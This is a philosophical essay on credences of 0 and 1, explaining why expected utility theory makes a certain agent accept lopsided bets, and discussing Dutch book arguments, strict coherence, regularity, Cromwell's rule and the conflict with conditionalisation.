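# Betting when certain: credences of 1 and 0, extreme gambles, and AI agents that are sure of their goals

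## Credence, expected utility and the bet a certain agent must take

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in rain is certain it will rain, someone with credence 0 is certain it won't, and someone with credence 0.5 thinks rain is as likely as not. Most philosophers who work with credences hold that rational ones obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. According to the standard theory of rational choice, an agent that gives a claim a credence of exactly 1 should stake everything it has on that claim to gain a penny. This is a strange result, and philosophers disagree about whether the mistake lies in the theory of choice, in the credence of 1, or in the feeling that the bet is foolish.

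According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number representing how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each possible case, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that case. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mushroom that may be a harmless paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Eating it leaves the agent satisfied in one case and dead in the other, while leaving it alone means going hungry in both. Suppose hunger has utility 0, a good meal 10 and death −10,000. With credence 0.99 that the mushroom is harmless, eating has an expected utility of 9.9 − 100, or −90.1, so the agent should go hungry. With credence 0.9999, eating has an expected utility of about 9, so the agent should eat.

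Economists often use expected utility theory to predict what people do, and its predictions are wrong in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that these failures do not settle whether people should choose by expected utility. The puzzle about certainty concerns the theory as advice on how to choose.

### Betting rates, Dutch books and weak dominance

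Bets give the simplest link between credence and choice. A unit bet on rain pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it does not. If your credence in rain is 0.8, the bet's expected payoff is 80p, so 80p is the most you should pay for it, provided you care only about money and every pound matters to you as much as the last. That price is your betting rate. Selling a unit bet on rain for 80p is equivalent to buying a unit bet against rain for 20p, because either way you gain 80p if it stays dry and lose 20p if it rains.

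The betting interpretation of credence reverses this reasoning and defines a person's credence as their betting rate. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, says the idea is prominent in the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability. The idea is attractive because bets would measure belief as a balance measures mass, with the £1 stake serving as the standard kilogram.

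It also yields an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets, bought or sold, whose prices guarantee a net loss, and the philosopher Hajek calls credences incoherent if they leave an agent open to one. Peterson gives a simple example in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone has credence 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will not. They should therefore be happy to pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. Together the bets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The argument goes back to a passing remark by Ramsey, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, there is still debate about what he meant to show by it.

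An agent can be certain of rain, and give no rain a credence of 0, without accepting bets that together lose money in every case. Its credences still add up to 1. More generally, an agent whose credences obey the rules of probability, and who values bets by their expected payoff, accepts only bets whose expected payoff is at least zero. The expected payoff of a bundle of bets is the sum of the expected payoffs of its parts, so it is also at least zero. A bundle that lost money in every case would have a negative expected payoff, so the agent's bets cannot form one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out this proof, known as the Converse Dutch Book Theorem. The proof does not require credences to be below 1.

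However, the theorem rules out only guaranteed losses. Suppose the agent that is certain of rain pays £1, as its betting rate allows, for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Keeping the pound weakly dominates buying the bet, meaning that it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Yet the agent assigns both options the same expected utility, because it has credence 0 in the case where they differ. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must give every possible proposition a credence above 0, a rule they call regularity.

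### A penny against everything

Now improve the offer slightly, so that the agent stands to gain something. A bet gains *g* if a proposition *p* is true and loses *L* if *p* is false. For an agent with credence *c* in *p*, the bet has an expected utility of *cg* − (1 − *c*)*L*, and refusing it has an expected utility of 0. The agent should accept when the first figure is above zero, which rearranges to

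*c*/(1 − *c*) > *L*/*g*.

The left side is the agent's odds on *p*, and the right side is the possible loss as a multiple of the possible gain. When the gain is one penny, the limits are as follows.

| Credence in *p* | Odds, *c*/(1 − *c*) | The agent accepts any loss below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1p |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99p |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | £99.99 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | £9,999.99 |
| 1 | no finite value | no limit |

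Less than a hundredth of the credence scale separates 0.99 from 0.999999, but the acceptable loss grows about ten-thousandfold between them. The essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* makes the same observation about 0.9999 and 0.99999, which look like close neighbours until one turns them into odds of 9,999 and 99,999. Credence 1 is not the next step in that series. At credence 1 the possible loss enters the sum multiplied by zero, so it contributes nothing whether it is a pound, a house or a city, and the expected utility of the bet is simply one penny. (Infinite losses raise difficulties of their own, since zero times infinity has no agreed value.)

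The penny bet is a lopsided gamble, an offer whose possible loss is vastly larger than its possible gain, or the reverse. Unlike with the £1 purchase, refusing does not weakly dominate accepting, because an agent who refuses is a penny worse off if *p* is true. Accepting also has strictly higher expected utility for the agent, whereas buying and refusing were tied in the £1 case. A rule against weakly dominated options would therefore rule out the £1 purchase but allow the penny bet.

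The agent sees the bet as a free penny, and only someone with a little doubt can see the danger. If the agent stakes £1 million against a penny, a bystander with credence 0.999999 in *p* would calculate an expected loss of about 99p. The book chapter *Rationality* describes a character, Coraline, who accepts a bet at very long odds that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She remembers the date from a history book and thinks of the bet as a free dollar. She is right about the date and wins, but the bet is still wildly irrational, according to the chapter, because neither memory nor history books are reliable enough to support such odds. Coraline treated "Should I take this bet?" as though it were "Should I take this bet, given that the battle was in 1415?" These are different questions for most of us, but they always have the same answer for an agent with credence 1 in the date, which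 is one way to describe what is alarming about credence 1.

The same thing happens with a credence of 0, with prizes in place of losses. Suppose someone offers an agent a free lottery ticket with a prize of £100 million. If the agent thinks its chance of winning is one in ten million, the ticket is worth £10 to it in expected money. If its credence in winning is 0, the ticket is worth nothing to it, even if the prize were a thousand times larger. The agent has no reason to take the ticket, although taking it weakly dominates leaving it. If offered a choice between the ticket and a penny, it should take the penny. If the agent sells such a ticket for a penny and promises to pay the prize itself, it makes the original penny bet, this time on the proposition that the ticket will lose.

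### Quick ways out

The trouble may come from counting in money. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a gamble now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff in money is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli, a cousin, answered that a given sum matters less to the rich than to the poor, and proposed that the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm. On that proposal, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who owns £1,000 should pay at most £10.95 to play.

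Logarithmic utility makes an uncertain agent more careful. Suppose someone owns £10,000 and may stake all but the last pound to gain a penny. In money, the possible loss is about a million times the gain, so a credence of about 0.999999 in winning is enough to accept. In logarithmic utility, the loss is about 9.2 million times the gain, and the agent needs a credence of about 0.9999999. But at credence 1 the agent accepts on either scale. If we measure *g* and *L* in utility from the start, *L* already includes everything that makes ruin worse than the loss of the money alone, and the inequality is unchanged. Even if utility has a floor, so that no outcome is worse than some fixed amount, an agent with credence 1 will risk falling to that floor for any gain.

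A better objection is that the offer itself may be evidence, since someone who proposes to pay a penny against a house probably knows something. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that an agent's willingness to bet on *p* depends on its credence that *p* would be true if it made the bet, given that it has the opportunity to make it, rather than on its present credence in *p*. They credit the basic idea to Ramsey, who compared it to the way that introducing a charge to measure an electric field alters the field.

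This is a good reply for very high credences below 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.999999 in *p* and thinks that a stranger is a thousand times more likely to propose an extreme bet if *p* is false. Once the stranger proposes one, the agent's odds fall from 999,999 to about 1,000 and its credence to about 0.999. It should now refuse to risk £9,000 to win a penny, a bet that its earlier credence would have supported. An agent with credence 1 isn't protected in this way, because no evidence that it thought possible, including a suspicious offer, can lower that credence.

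There is an exception when the bet would affect whether *p* is true. I may be sure that I will buy no bets today, but I should not buy a bet on that proposition, since buying it would make the proposition false. Rees mentions a related case, in which nobody could collect the winnings. The bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 from customers who bet that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would end the world. In these cases a certain agent can refuse the bet and still follow expected utility. Few bets are like this, though. A bet on the date of a battle, for example, has no effect on when the battle took place.

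Roger Clarke, a philosopher who identifies belief with credence 1, holds instead that offering the bet can lower the agent's credence. For Clarke, credence depends on which possibilities a person takes seriously in a given context. Someone can have credence 1 at noon that Strasbourg is in France and then lose it when a bookmaker names enormous stakes, because the stakes make them take seriously possibilities they had neglected. The agent therefore never has to take the bet. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, replies that even at noon, before anyone offers the bet, a person does not regard it as fair to stake all their possessions against £1 on the location of Strasbourg. The reply has force as long as credence has something to do with the odds a person considers fair. Clarke could deny that connection, but would then need to explain in some other way what a credence of 1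 is.

The last quick way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that bets reveal credences, and there are good reasons to do so. Some people dislike gambling and would refuse every bet, whatever they believed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the betting interpretation "indefensible", partly because money is a poor measure of utility and partly because making a bet can change the beliefs it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson prefer to understand credences as states that both track the truth and guide behaviour of every kind, including betting.

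All this bears on how to find out what an agent's credences are. It doesn't change the conclusion about the penny bet, because that argument started with an agent whose credence is 1, however anyone came to know it, and worked out which choice maximizes expected utility. Refusing to gamble does not help much either. Peterson reports the objection that a person who refuses all bets can have any credences and never lose money to a bookmaker, but Rabinowicz and Eriksson remark that all action under uncertainty is in a sense betting. The person with the mushroom has to decide whether to eat it even though no bookmaker is involved. If their credence that it is harmless is exactly 1, they should eat it to avoid the slightest pang of hunger, however bad they think it would be to die.

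### Certain of what?

People often say they are "certain" when their credence is below 1. Keefe notes an informal sense in which we count as certain of what we had for breakfast. Hardly anyone would bet their house on that memory to win a penny, which suggests that the informal sense covers credences that are very high but short of 1. Even when an agent's credence is 1, it matters what the agent is certain of, and discussions of certainty often conflate three different things.

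The penny bet involves certainty about a fact, such as that it will rain, that the battle was in 1415, or that the mushroom is a paddy straw. The certainty of a reward is a property of an option, and it belongs to a separate debate about risk. The essay *The Allais Paradox* offers a choice between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The gamble is worth about $26,200 on average, but most people prefer the sure $24,000. The essay then offers a choice between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. This is the first choice with each chance of winning multiplied by 0.34, so an agent that maximises expected utility must choose the same prize both times. Many people switch to the larger prize. The switch has to do with how people value a guarantee, and they can make it without being overconfident about any fact.

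A person who will give up a lot for a guarantee should hate the penny bet if they have any doubt about *p*, because it trades a safe position for a small risk of ruin. If they become certain of *p*, they should like the bet, because from their point of view it now guarantees them a penny.

An agent can also be certain about its goal, giving probability 1 to one account of what it should maximise. For example, a trustee managing a child's estate might be certain that the child's interest consists in the size of the fund. The trustee may be unsure about every fact that affects the fund, from share prices to the weather, and properly cautious about all of them. Yet if selling the child's home would add one penny to the fund, the trustee should sell. Losing the home would count against the sale only on some other account of the child's interest, and the trustee gives every other account a credence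 of 0.

This is the penny bet again, with *p* as the proposition that only the fund matters. To use the inequality, a trustee with some doubt would have to compare a penny on one account of the child's interest with a home on the other, and it is not obvious what common scale would serve. This problem does not arise with mushrooms, and a trustee who is certain never has to make the comparison.

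## The betting argument against certainty

An agent fails de Finetti's test only if its credences lead to a loss in every case, so an agent that is certain of rain can pay £1 for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and still pass. In 1955 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony published a stricter test, which an agent fails if its credences lead it to bets that can lose and cannot win. Only agents with regular credences pass, so the test gives an argument for regularity.

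### From coherence to strict coherence

Flaminio (2021), in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, describes both tests as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler. The agent is the bookmaker and announces betting rates *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ for the propositions *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ. The gambler then chooses a stake *s*ᵢ for each proposition. If *s*ᵢ is positive, the agent sells a bet that pays *s*ᵢ if *p*ᵢ is true, at a price of *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. If *s*ᵢ is negative, the two swap roles and the agent buys. In any given case the agent's total gain is

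Σ *s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ),

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if *p*ᵢ is true in that case and 0 if it is false. The betting rates are coherent, in de Finetti's sense, if no choice of stakes makes this total negative in every possible case. They are strictly coherent if any stakes that make the total negative in one possible case make it positive in another.

Betting rates fail Shimony's test when someone could choose stakes at which the agent "can at best lose nothing" and does lose something in at least one possible eventuality, according to his definition as quoted in Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book. Shimony called the standard simply "coherence", and the mathematician John Kemeny called it "strict fairness". The term "strict coherence" comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, according to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*.

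Carnap was trying to build an inductive logic, a theory that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Its measures of support obeyed the rules of probability, and critics complained that Carnap had not justified these rules. Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, used bets to justify them. The numbers are fair betting rates by de Finetti's standard exactly when they satisfy the ordinary axioms of probability. To meet Shimony's standard as well, they must satisfy one more axiom, which amounts to regularity and which Kemeny called "highly controversial". Shimony had argued that strictly coherent credences must be regular, and Kemeny argued that regular credences are strictly coherent. Tang recounts that by 1971 Carnap took them to have shown that the two conditions are equivalent.

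### The proof in both directions

Suppose *p* is possible and an agent gives it credence 0. The agent's betting rate for *p* is then 0, so it may sell, for nothing, a bet that pays £1 if *p* is true. Selling loses the agent £1 if *p* is true, which is possible, and makes no difference if *p* is false. Refusing to sell therefore weakly dominates selling.

The size of the payout makes no difference, because the agent's fair price is still zero for a bet that pays £1 million. The argument also covers credence 1, since an agent with credence 1 in *p* has credence 0 in its negation. Shimony's version, as Tang presents it, uses a bet in which the agent gains nothing if *p* is true and loses *y* dollars if *p* is false, where *y* can be any amount.

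For the converse, suppose there are finitely many possible cases, and the agent's credences in them, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, are all above 0. The agent makes some finite set of bets at its own betting rates, and the bets together leave it with a gain or loss of *x*₁ in the first case, *x*₂ in the second, and so on. Every bet at the agent's betting rate has an expected gain of zero, so the whole set does too:

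*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ = 0.

If the agent loses money in the first case, *x*₁ is negative. Because *c*₁ is above 0, the first term is also negative, so some other term must be positive for the sum to be zero. The agent therefore gains in at least one other case. For example, a loss of £100 in a case with credence 0.001 reduces the sum by 10p, so the other terms must add up to 10p. If the credence in the losing case were 0, the loss would not change the sum, and no gain would have to balance it.

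An agent can always satisfy the rule when there are finitely many cases, for instance by giving each of *n* cases a credence of 1/*n*. It may not be able to when there are infinitely many.

### Agents with gaps in their credences

The proof assumes that the agent has a credence in the proposition that causes the trouble. Real agents have no credence in most propositions, so some of them can violate the intent of regularity while satisfying the rule as stated. Pettigrew (2018), in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, imagines someone with credences in only two propositions: that it will be rainy tomorrow, and that it will be both rainy and hot. Suppose both credences are 0.5. Rain and heat are logically independent, so it could be rainy and cool. But the credence in rain should be the sum of the credences in rainy-and-hot and rainy-and-cool. That leaves 0 for rainy-and-cool, so the person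 has ruled out a possibility without having a credence in it.

Pettigrew therefore proposes a stronger rule. It must be possible to extend the agent's credences to all propositions built from the ones it has considered, while obeying the rules of probability and giving every possible proposition a credence above 0. The person in the example breaks this rule, because every extension gives rainy-and-cool a credence of 0.

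One could say that this person is committed to a credence of 0 in rainy-and-cool and may bet accordingly, and then reuse the simple argument. Pettigrew also gives a version that uses only the credences the person actually has. At a credence of 0.5, £5 is a fair price for a bet that pays £10, so the person will sell a £10 bet on rain for £5 and buy a £10 bet on rain and heat for £5.

| Tomorrow | Bet sold, on rain | Bet bought, on rain and heat | Total |
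|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and hot | −£5 | +£5 | £0 |
| Rainy and cool | −£5 | −£5 | −£10 |
| Dry | +£5 | −£5 | £0 |

Pettigrew proves geometrically that someone can always construct such a set of bets against credences that have no regular extension. The weather example can be drawn on a graph, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in rain and heat on the vertical axis. Each possible case is also a point on the graph, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Rainy and hot is (1, 1), rainy and cool is (1, 0), and dry is (0, 0). These points are the corners of a triangle.

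De Finetti observed that credences obey the rules of probability exactly when their point lies in this triangle, edges included. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights are the agent's credences in the three cases. For a point strictly inside the triangle, all three weights are above 0, so the credences have a regular extension. The person in the example is at (0.5, 0.5), halfway along the edge from dry to rainy-and-hot. Averaging the corners gives that point only if the third corner, rainy and cool, has weight 0.

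A line drawn along that edge has the whole triangle on one side. An arrow at right angles to the line, pointing into the triangle, has coordinates (1, −1). These are the stakes in the bookmaker's game, which consists of selling a bet on rain and buying a bet of the same size on rain and heat. The bets lose at the corner off the line and break even at the other two. With more propositions, the triangle becomes a solid in many dimensions and the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. A standard theorem guarantees that every boundary point of the solid has a hyperplane through it with the whole solid on one side. The direction at right angles to that hyperplane gives the stakes.

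The same picture explains the converse. Any line through a point inside the triangle has corners on both sides, so a bet that loses at one corner wins at another. Flaminio proves that the strictly coherent betting rates are exactly those in the interior, even for propositions that can be partly true.

Having no credence in a possibility does not by itself break Pettigrew's rule, provided one could fill the gap with a credence above 0. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* counts such a gap as a second way to violate regularity. Several philosophers have held that people deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own choices. If they are right, every deliberating agent is irregular by Hájek's standard. The betting argument does not work against such an agent, because an agent with no credence in a proposition has no betting rate for it.

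### Possible in what sense?

What regularity requires depends on what "possible" means. Pettigrew leaves this open and asks only that the word have the same sense as in the ordinary Dutch book argument, where a loss is sure if it happens in all possible cases. But the meaning of "possible" is unsettled there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet that something is red and green all over, which is sure to lose even though no rule of formal logic guarantees the loss.

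Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap meant logical possibility. On the narrowest reading, a proposition is logically possible if the laws of logic alone do not rule it out, so many absurd propositions count as possible. Hájek's example is "Clinton is the number 17". It isn't a contradiction in formal logic, but anyone who understands it can know that it is false, so a credence of 0 seems rational. The axioms of probability are not truths of logic either, so this version of the rule would require an agent to have some credence that they are false. The betting argument seems weak in these cases, because an agent that gives away a bet on Clinton's being a number runs no risk that anyone should care about.

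A broader notion of possibility excludes whatever we can know to be false by reflection alone, which handles the example of Clinton and the number 17. David Lewis, one of the best-known defenders of regularity, used a different notion, metaphysical possibility, which covers every way the world could have been. Hájek replies that the world could have contained no thinking things. Lewis's rule requires a thinker to give this possibility a credence above 0, and so to pay something for a bet on it. But the thinker would lose that bet whenever there was a thinker to make it. Regularity therefore requires a credence that seems irrational by the ordinary Dutch book argument.

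Lewis's rule is too lenient in other ways. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O, even though chemists had to discover its composition. Tang points out that if they are right, the rule would have let people be certain that water is H₂O before they had any evidence for it.

These examples suggest that the rule should concern what is possible from the agent's point of view. Hájek calls such possibilities "live" and considers this the most promising version of the rule. A live possibility might be one compatible with everything the agent believes, or one the agent is not certain is false. The existence of the thinker is no longer a problem, because a world without thinkers is not live for anyone. But Hájek argues that this version also fails, and the main counterexample is a dart that could land on any of infinitely many points.

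The appeal to live possibilities has a problem even when there are only finitely many possibilities. Tang's example is the proposition that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. If a possibility is live only when it is compatible with what I believe, and I believe that no asteroid hit, then the rule allows me to be certain that none did. If a possibility is live only when I am not certain it is false, no one can break the rule, because becoming certain of a proposition removes every possibility in which it is false. An agent could then stake its house on the date of a battle and still satisfy the rule.

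Tang proposes a version between these extremes. An agent should give *p* credence 1 only if we can tell by reflection alone that the agent could not have credence 1 in *p* while *p* was false. This allows me to be certain that I exist, since I could not be certain of it without existing. It also allows God to be certain about the asteroid, assuming that an omniscient being cannot be both certain and wrong. It does not allow me to be certain that no asteroid hit, because I could be certain of that and be mistaken.

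This proposal also repairs a gap that Tang finds in Shimony's argument. An agent who has made the free bet on *p* loses if *p* is false. But even if *p* might be false, the agent may not be able to lose, because there may be no possible case in which *p* is false and the agent has made the bet. For example, I might not have existed, but then I could not have bet on my existence. The betting argument therefore supports a ban only on certainty that could turn out to be mistaken, which still includes certainty about ordinary facts such as the date of a battle or the kind of mushroom on a plate.

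### Does a merely possible loss show irrationality?

A semi-Dutch book may never cost the agent anything, unlike an ordinary Dutch book, which guarantees a loss. Hájek remarks, about Dutch books in general, that only people who go to Venice risk a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason to stay away. Defenders of strict coherence can reply that visitors to Venice get something in return for the risk, while the seller of the free bet gets nothing whatever happens.

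The reply depends on the principle that rational agents avoid weakly dominated options, and defenders cannot easily replace that principle with the usual explanation of what is wrong with Dutch books. Ramsey, and later the philosopher Brian Skyrms, thought that the lost money only illustrates a deeper fault: the agent puts two different values on the same thing. Someone who pays $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1 makes this mistake. The agent that is certain of rain values both the bet on rain and a pound in the hand at £1, which is consistent given its credences. Hájek concludes that semi-Dutch books do not illustrate an inconsistency even by analogy.

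Expected utility theory permits the agent to sell the free bet but doesn't require it to, because selling and refusing both have an expected utility of 0. The agent could keep its credence of 0 and never sell by adopting a policy of refusing weakly dominated options whenever expected utilities are tied. This policy doesn't answer the argument as Pettigrew formulates it, because he objects to the agent's credences for permitting a weakly dominated choice, whether or not the agent ever makes one. A defender of the argument could add that an agent that takes care to avoid the loss is treating the losing case as something that might happen, which is hard to reconcile with a credence of 0.

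I think this defence is fair, but it limits what the argument can show. If one option weakly dominates another, it does at least as well in every case, so its expected utility is at least as high whatever the agent's credences are. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore never required to choose a weakly dominated option. This means the argument from weak dominance never applies to a bet that an agent is required to take when it is sure of something, such as the penny bet.

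The agent's indifference can also benefit it, because an agent with credence 0 in *p* is as willing to receive a free bet on *p* as to give one away, and receiving one can only help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection by Hájek to ordinary Dutch book arguments, that credences which expose an agent to a sure loss also expose it to a sure gain. Hájek's remedy is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. The same remedy works here, because an agent with a small positive credence in *p* will gladly take the free bet and will refuse to give it away. It therefore has every possible gain that the agent with credence 0 has, without the possible loss.

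An agent that does not believe it will lose is harder to answer. According to Hájek, such an agent can consistently admit that the losing case is logically possible without being troubled by it, because it is 100% confident that the case will not arise. He adds that an omniscient God would be open to semi-Dutch books on every subject and "none the worse for it".

Tang's version of the rule handles the case of God, who could not be certain and wrong. For everyone else, defenders of the betting argument can object that the agent is appealing to the very credence they are criticising. A person who is certain that a mushroom is harmless will of course not worry that it is deadly. But this objection assumes that the person should have given some credence to its being deadly, which is what the betting argument was supposed to prove.

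Defenders can also support that assumption in another way. Tang reports the view that credence 1 requires incontrovertible evidence, and that we never have such evidence for a proposition that might be false. This seems to me a better reason not to be certain of the date of a battle, but it doesn't rely on bets. Hájek (2012), in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects all the defences of regularity he considers and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

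Strict coherence also conflicts with conditionalisation, another rule that philosophers defend with bets. This rule says that an agent who learns something should replace its credence in each proposition with its earlier credence in that proposition given the new evidence. Lewis proved that an agent with any other updating rule is open to a Dutch book of bets spread over time. But an agent that conditionalises becomes certain of its evidence. If it learns that the ground is wet, its credence that the ground is dry falls to 0, and it may then give away a bet that pays out if the ground is dry. Hájek reports that the philosopher John Earman saw this as a serious problem within Bayesianism, whose supporters like both Dutch book arguments and conditionalisation.

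One way to avoid the conflict is to apply regularity only to the credences an agent has before it learns anything, which, as Hájek notes, is how Lewis meant it. Shimony's original condition also allows certainty about what an agent has learned. It concerns conditional credences, and allows credence 1 in *p* given *q* when *q* logically implies *p*, so an agent may be certain that the ground is wet given that the ground is wet. But giving away the bet on dry ground is still weakly dominated after the agent has looked at the ground. Anyone who accepts the agent's new certainty has to accept that rational credences can permit a weakly dominated choice.

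## What certainty does to learning

When an agent conditionalises on evidence *e*, its new credence in a proposition *p* is a ratio of two old ones:

new(*p*) = old(*p* given *e*) = old(*p* and *e*) / old(*e*).

In effect, the agent deletes every case in which *e* is false and scales up its credences in the remaining cases until they add up to 1. Scaling up cannot change a credence of 0. If old(*p*) is 0, then old(*p* and *e*) is also 0, because *p* and *e* together cannot be more likely than *p* alone, so the ratio is 0. If old(*p*) is 1, the cases in which *p* is false contribute nothing to the credence in *e*, so old(*p* and *e*) equals old(*e*) and the ratio is 1. An agent that is certain of *p* therefore stays certain of it whatever it learns, provided it gave its evidence a credence above 0 beforehand.

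### A million to one against

Learning affects a very high credence differently from certainty, which is easiest to see in odds. Learning *e* multiplies an agent's odds on *p* by the probability of *e* if *p* is true, divided by the probability of *e* if *p* is false.

Suppose someone has credence 0.999999 that a mushroom is a harmless paddy straw rather than a death cap, and sends a slice to a laboratory. The laboratory always recognises a death cap, but it also reports a death cap for one paddy straw in a million because someone mixes up the samples. If the result is "death cap", the odds that the mushroom is a paddy straw fall from 999,999 to 1 to just under 1 to 1, and the credence falls to just under a half. The same result from a second, independent laboratory lowers the credence to about one in a million.

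| Credence in a paddy straw at the start | After one "death cap" result | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.999999999999 | 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with credence 1 that the mushroom is a paddy straw does learn something from the laboratory's result. Only a mix-up could have produced that result from a paddy straw, so the agent's credence in a mix-up rises from one in a million to 1, and it should now bet its house on the mix-up too.

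Such an agent also has no reason to test the mushroom. Take the utilities from the earlier example: 0 for hunger, 10 for a good meal and −10,000 for death. With credence 0.9999 that the mushroom is harmless, eating it untested has an expected utility of 8.999. If the agent first used a test that never errs, it would eat the mushroom only if it was harmless, and its expected utility would be 9.999. The test is therefore worth 1 unit of utility, a tenth of the value of a good meal. At credence 1, the expected utility is 10 with or without the test, so the agent should not pay anything for it.

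### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such credences "Cromwell's rule". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, nobody should give an event a probability of 1 unless logic can show it is true, or 0 unless logic can show it is false. The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650, asking the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

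Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's objection that someone who gives a claim zero probability "will never be influenced by any data". Lindley recommends leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon's being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese couldn't change the person's mind. Suppose each astronaut's sample is a hundred times likelier if the moon is made of cheese than if it isn't, and the astronauts' errors are independent. Then three samples raise a credence of one in a million to a half, and four raise it to 99%.

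In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis applies the same argument to the credences an agent has before it learns anything. He considers these credences reasonable only if conditionalising on any course of experience would lead to beliefs that are reasonable for someone with that experience. An agent that starts with a credence of 0 in something possible fails this standard, because it "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" however strong the evidence.

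This argument for regularity does not involve bets, so it avoids the dispute about whether a merely possible loss is a sign of irrationality. The agent will regard all contrary evidence as misleading, but Lewis does not need its agreement, because his standard covers every course of experience the agent might have, including those after which anyone else would change their mind. The argument is weaker for propositions that no experience could support. Giving credence 0 to the claim that the number of grains of sand on Earth was even at some moment in the Jurassic would be odd, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from learning the answer.

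### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Lindley. He recommends thinking in log odds, measured in decibels as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. On this scale an agent adds evidence instead of multiplying it. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence that is 100 times likelier if the proposition is true adds 20, which gives −20 decibels, or a credence of about 0.01. The distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Credences of 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other credence, and Yudkowsky concludes that they are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer.

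The choice of scale cannot settle whether to allow credences of 0 and 1. Odds and probabilities carry the same information, so one could equally conclude that infinite odds are harmless because they correspond to the ordinary number 1. Dropping 0 and 1 also breaks the rule for adding probabilities. An agent with credence 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain has credence 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 that it will either rain or not rain. To avoid this, the agent would have to stop adding credences in this way or leave some very simple propositions without a credence.

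Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to rederive theorems that rely on probabilities adding up to 1, but he argues that no real list of outcomes is complete, since a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. This is a good reason not to be certain that the die will show a number from 1 to 6. But an agent could add "anything else" to its list, and its credences would again add up to 1. Yudkowsky considers this catch-all and would rather do without it, but he offers no theory to replace standard probability theory.

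The blogger DragonGod (2017), in *P: 0 ⇐ P ⇐ 1*, replies that even if no evidence can bring an agent to certainty, the agent can start there, and gives "I exist" as an example. One commenter on the post agrees with Yudkowsky about ordinary facts but keeps probability 1 for logical truths, much as Lindley does. Some people would extend Cromwell's rule to logic as well, according to Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*. Another commenter on DragonGod's post offers a reason to extend it, since anyone can make a mistake in a proof. That gives a person reason to doubt a long proof, but it doesn't justify removing the number 1 from the theory. The case against dogmatism needs only Lindley's rule, which makes an exception for logical truths.

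### Certainty about the evidence

Yudkowsky observes that an agent would need infinitely strong evidence to become certain. An agent that conditionalises treats whatever it learns as evidence of that strength. The probability of *e* is 1 if *e* is true and 0 if *e* is false, so learning *e* multiplies the odds on *e* by one divided by zero. The agent's credence in *e* becomes 1, however low it was before.

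This is why regularity and conditionalisation conflict. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) gives the example of someone who learns that a die landed odd, so their credence in "even" falls from a half to 0.

Limiting regularity to initial credences, as Lewis does, removes the contradiction, but the dogmatism objection applies again after each observation. If the person misread a four as a five, no later evidence to which they gave a positive credence can correct the mistake. Lewis (1986) raises this objection himself in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, where he says that someone who conditionalises is ready to bet "at any odds" that they have not mistaken their evidence, and dismisses the possibility of a mistake forever.

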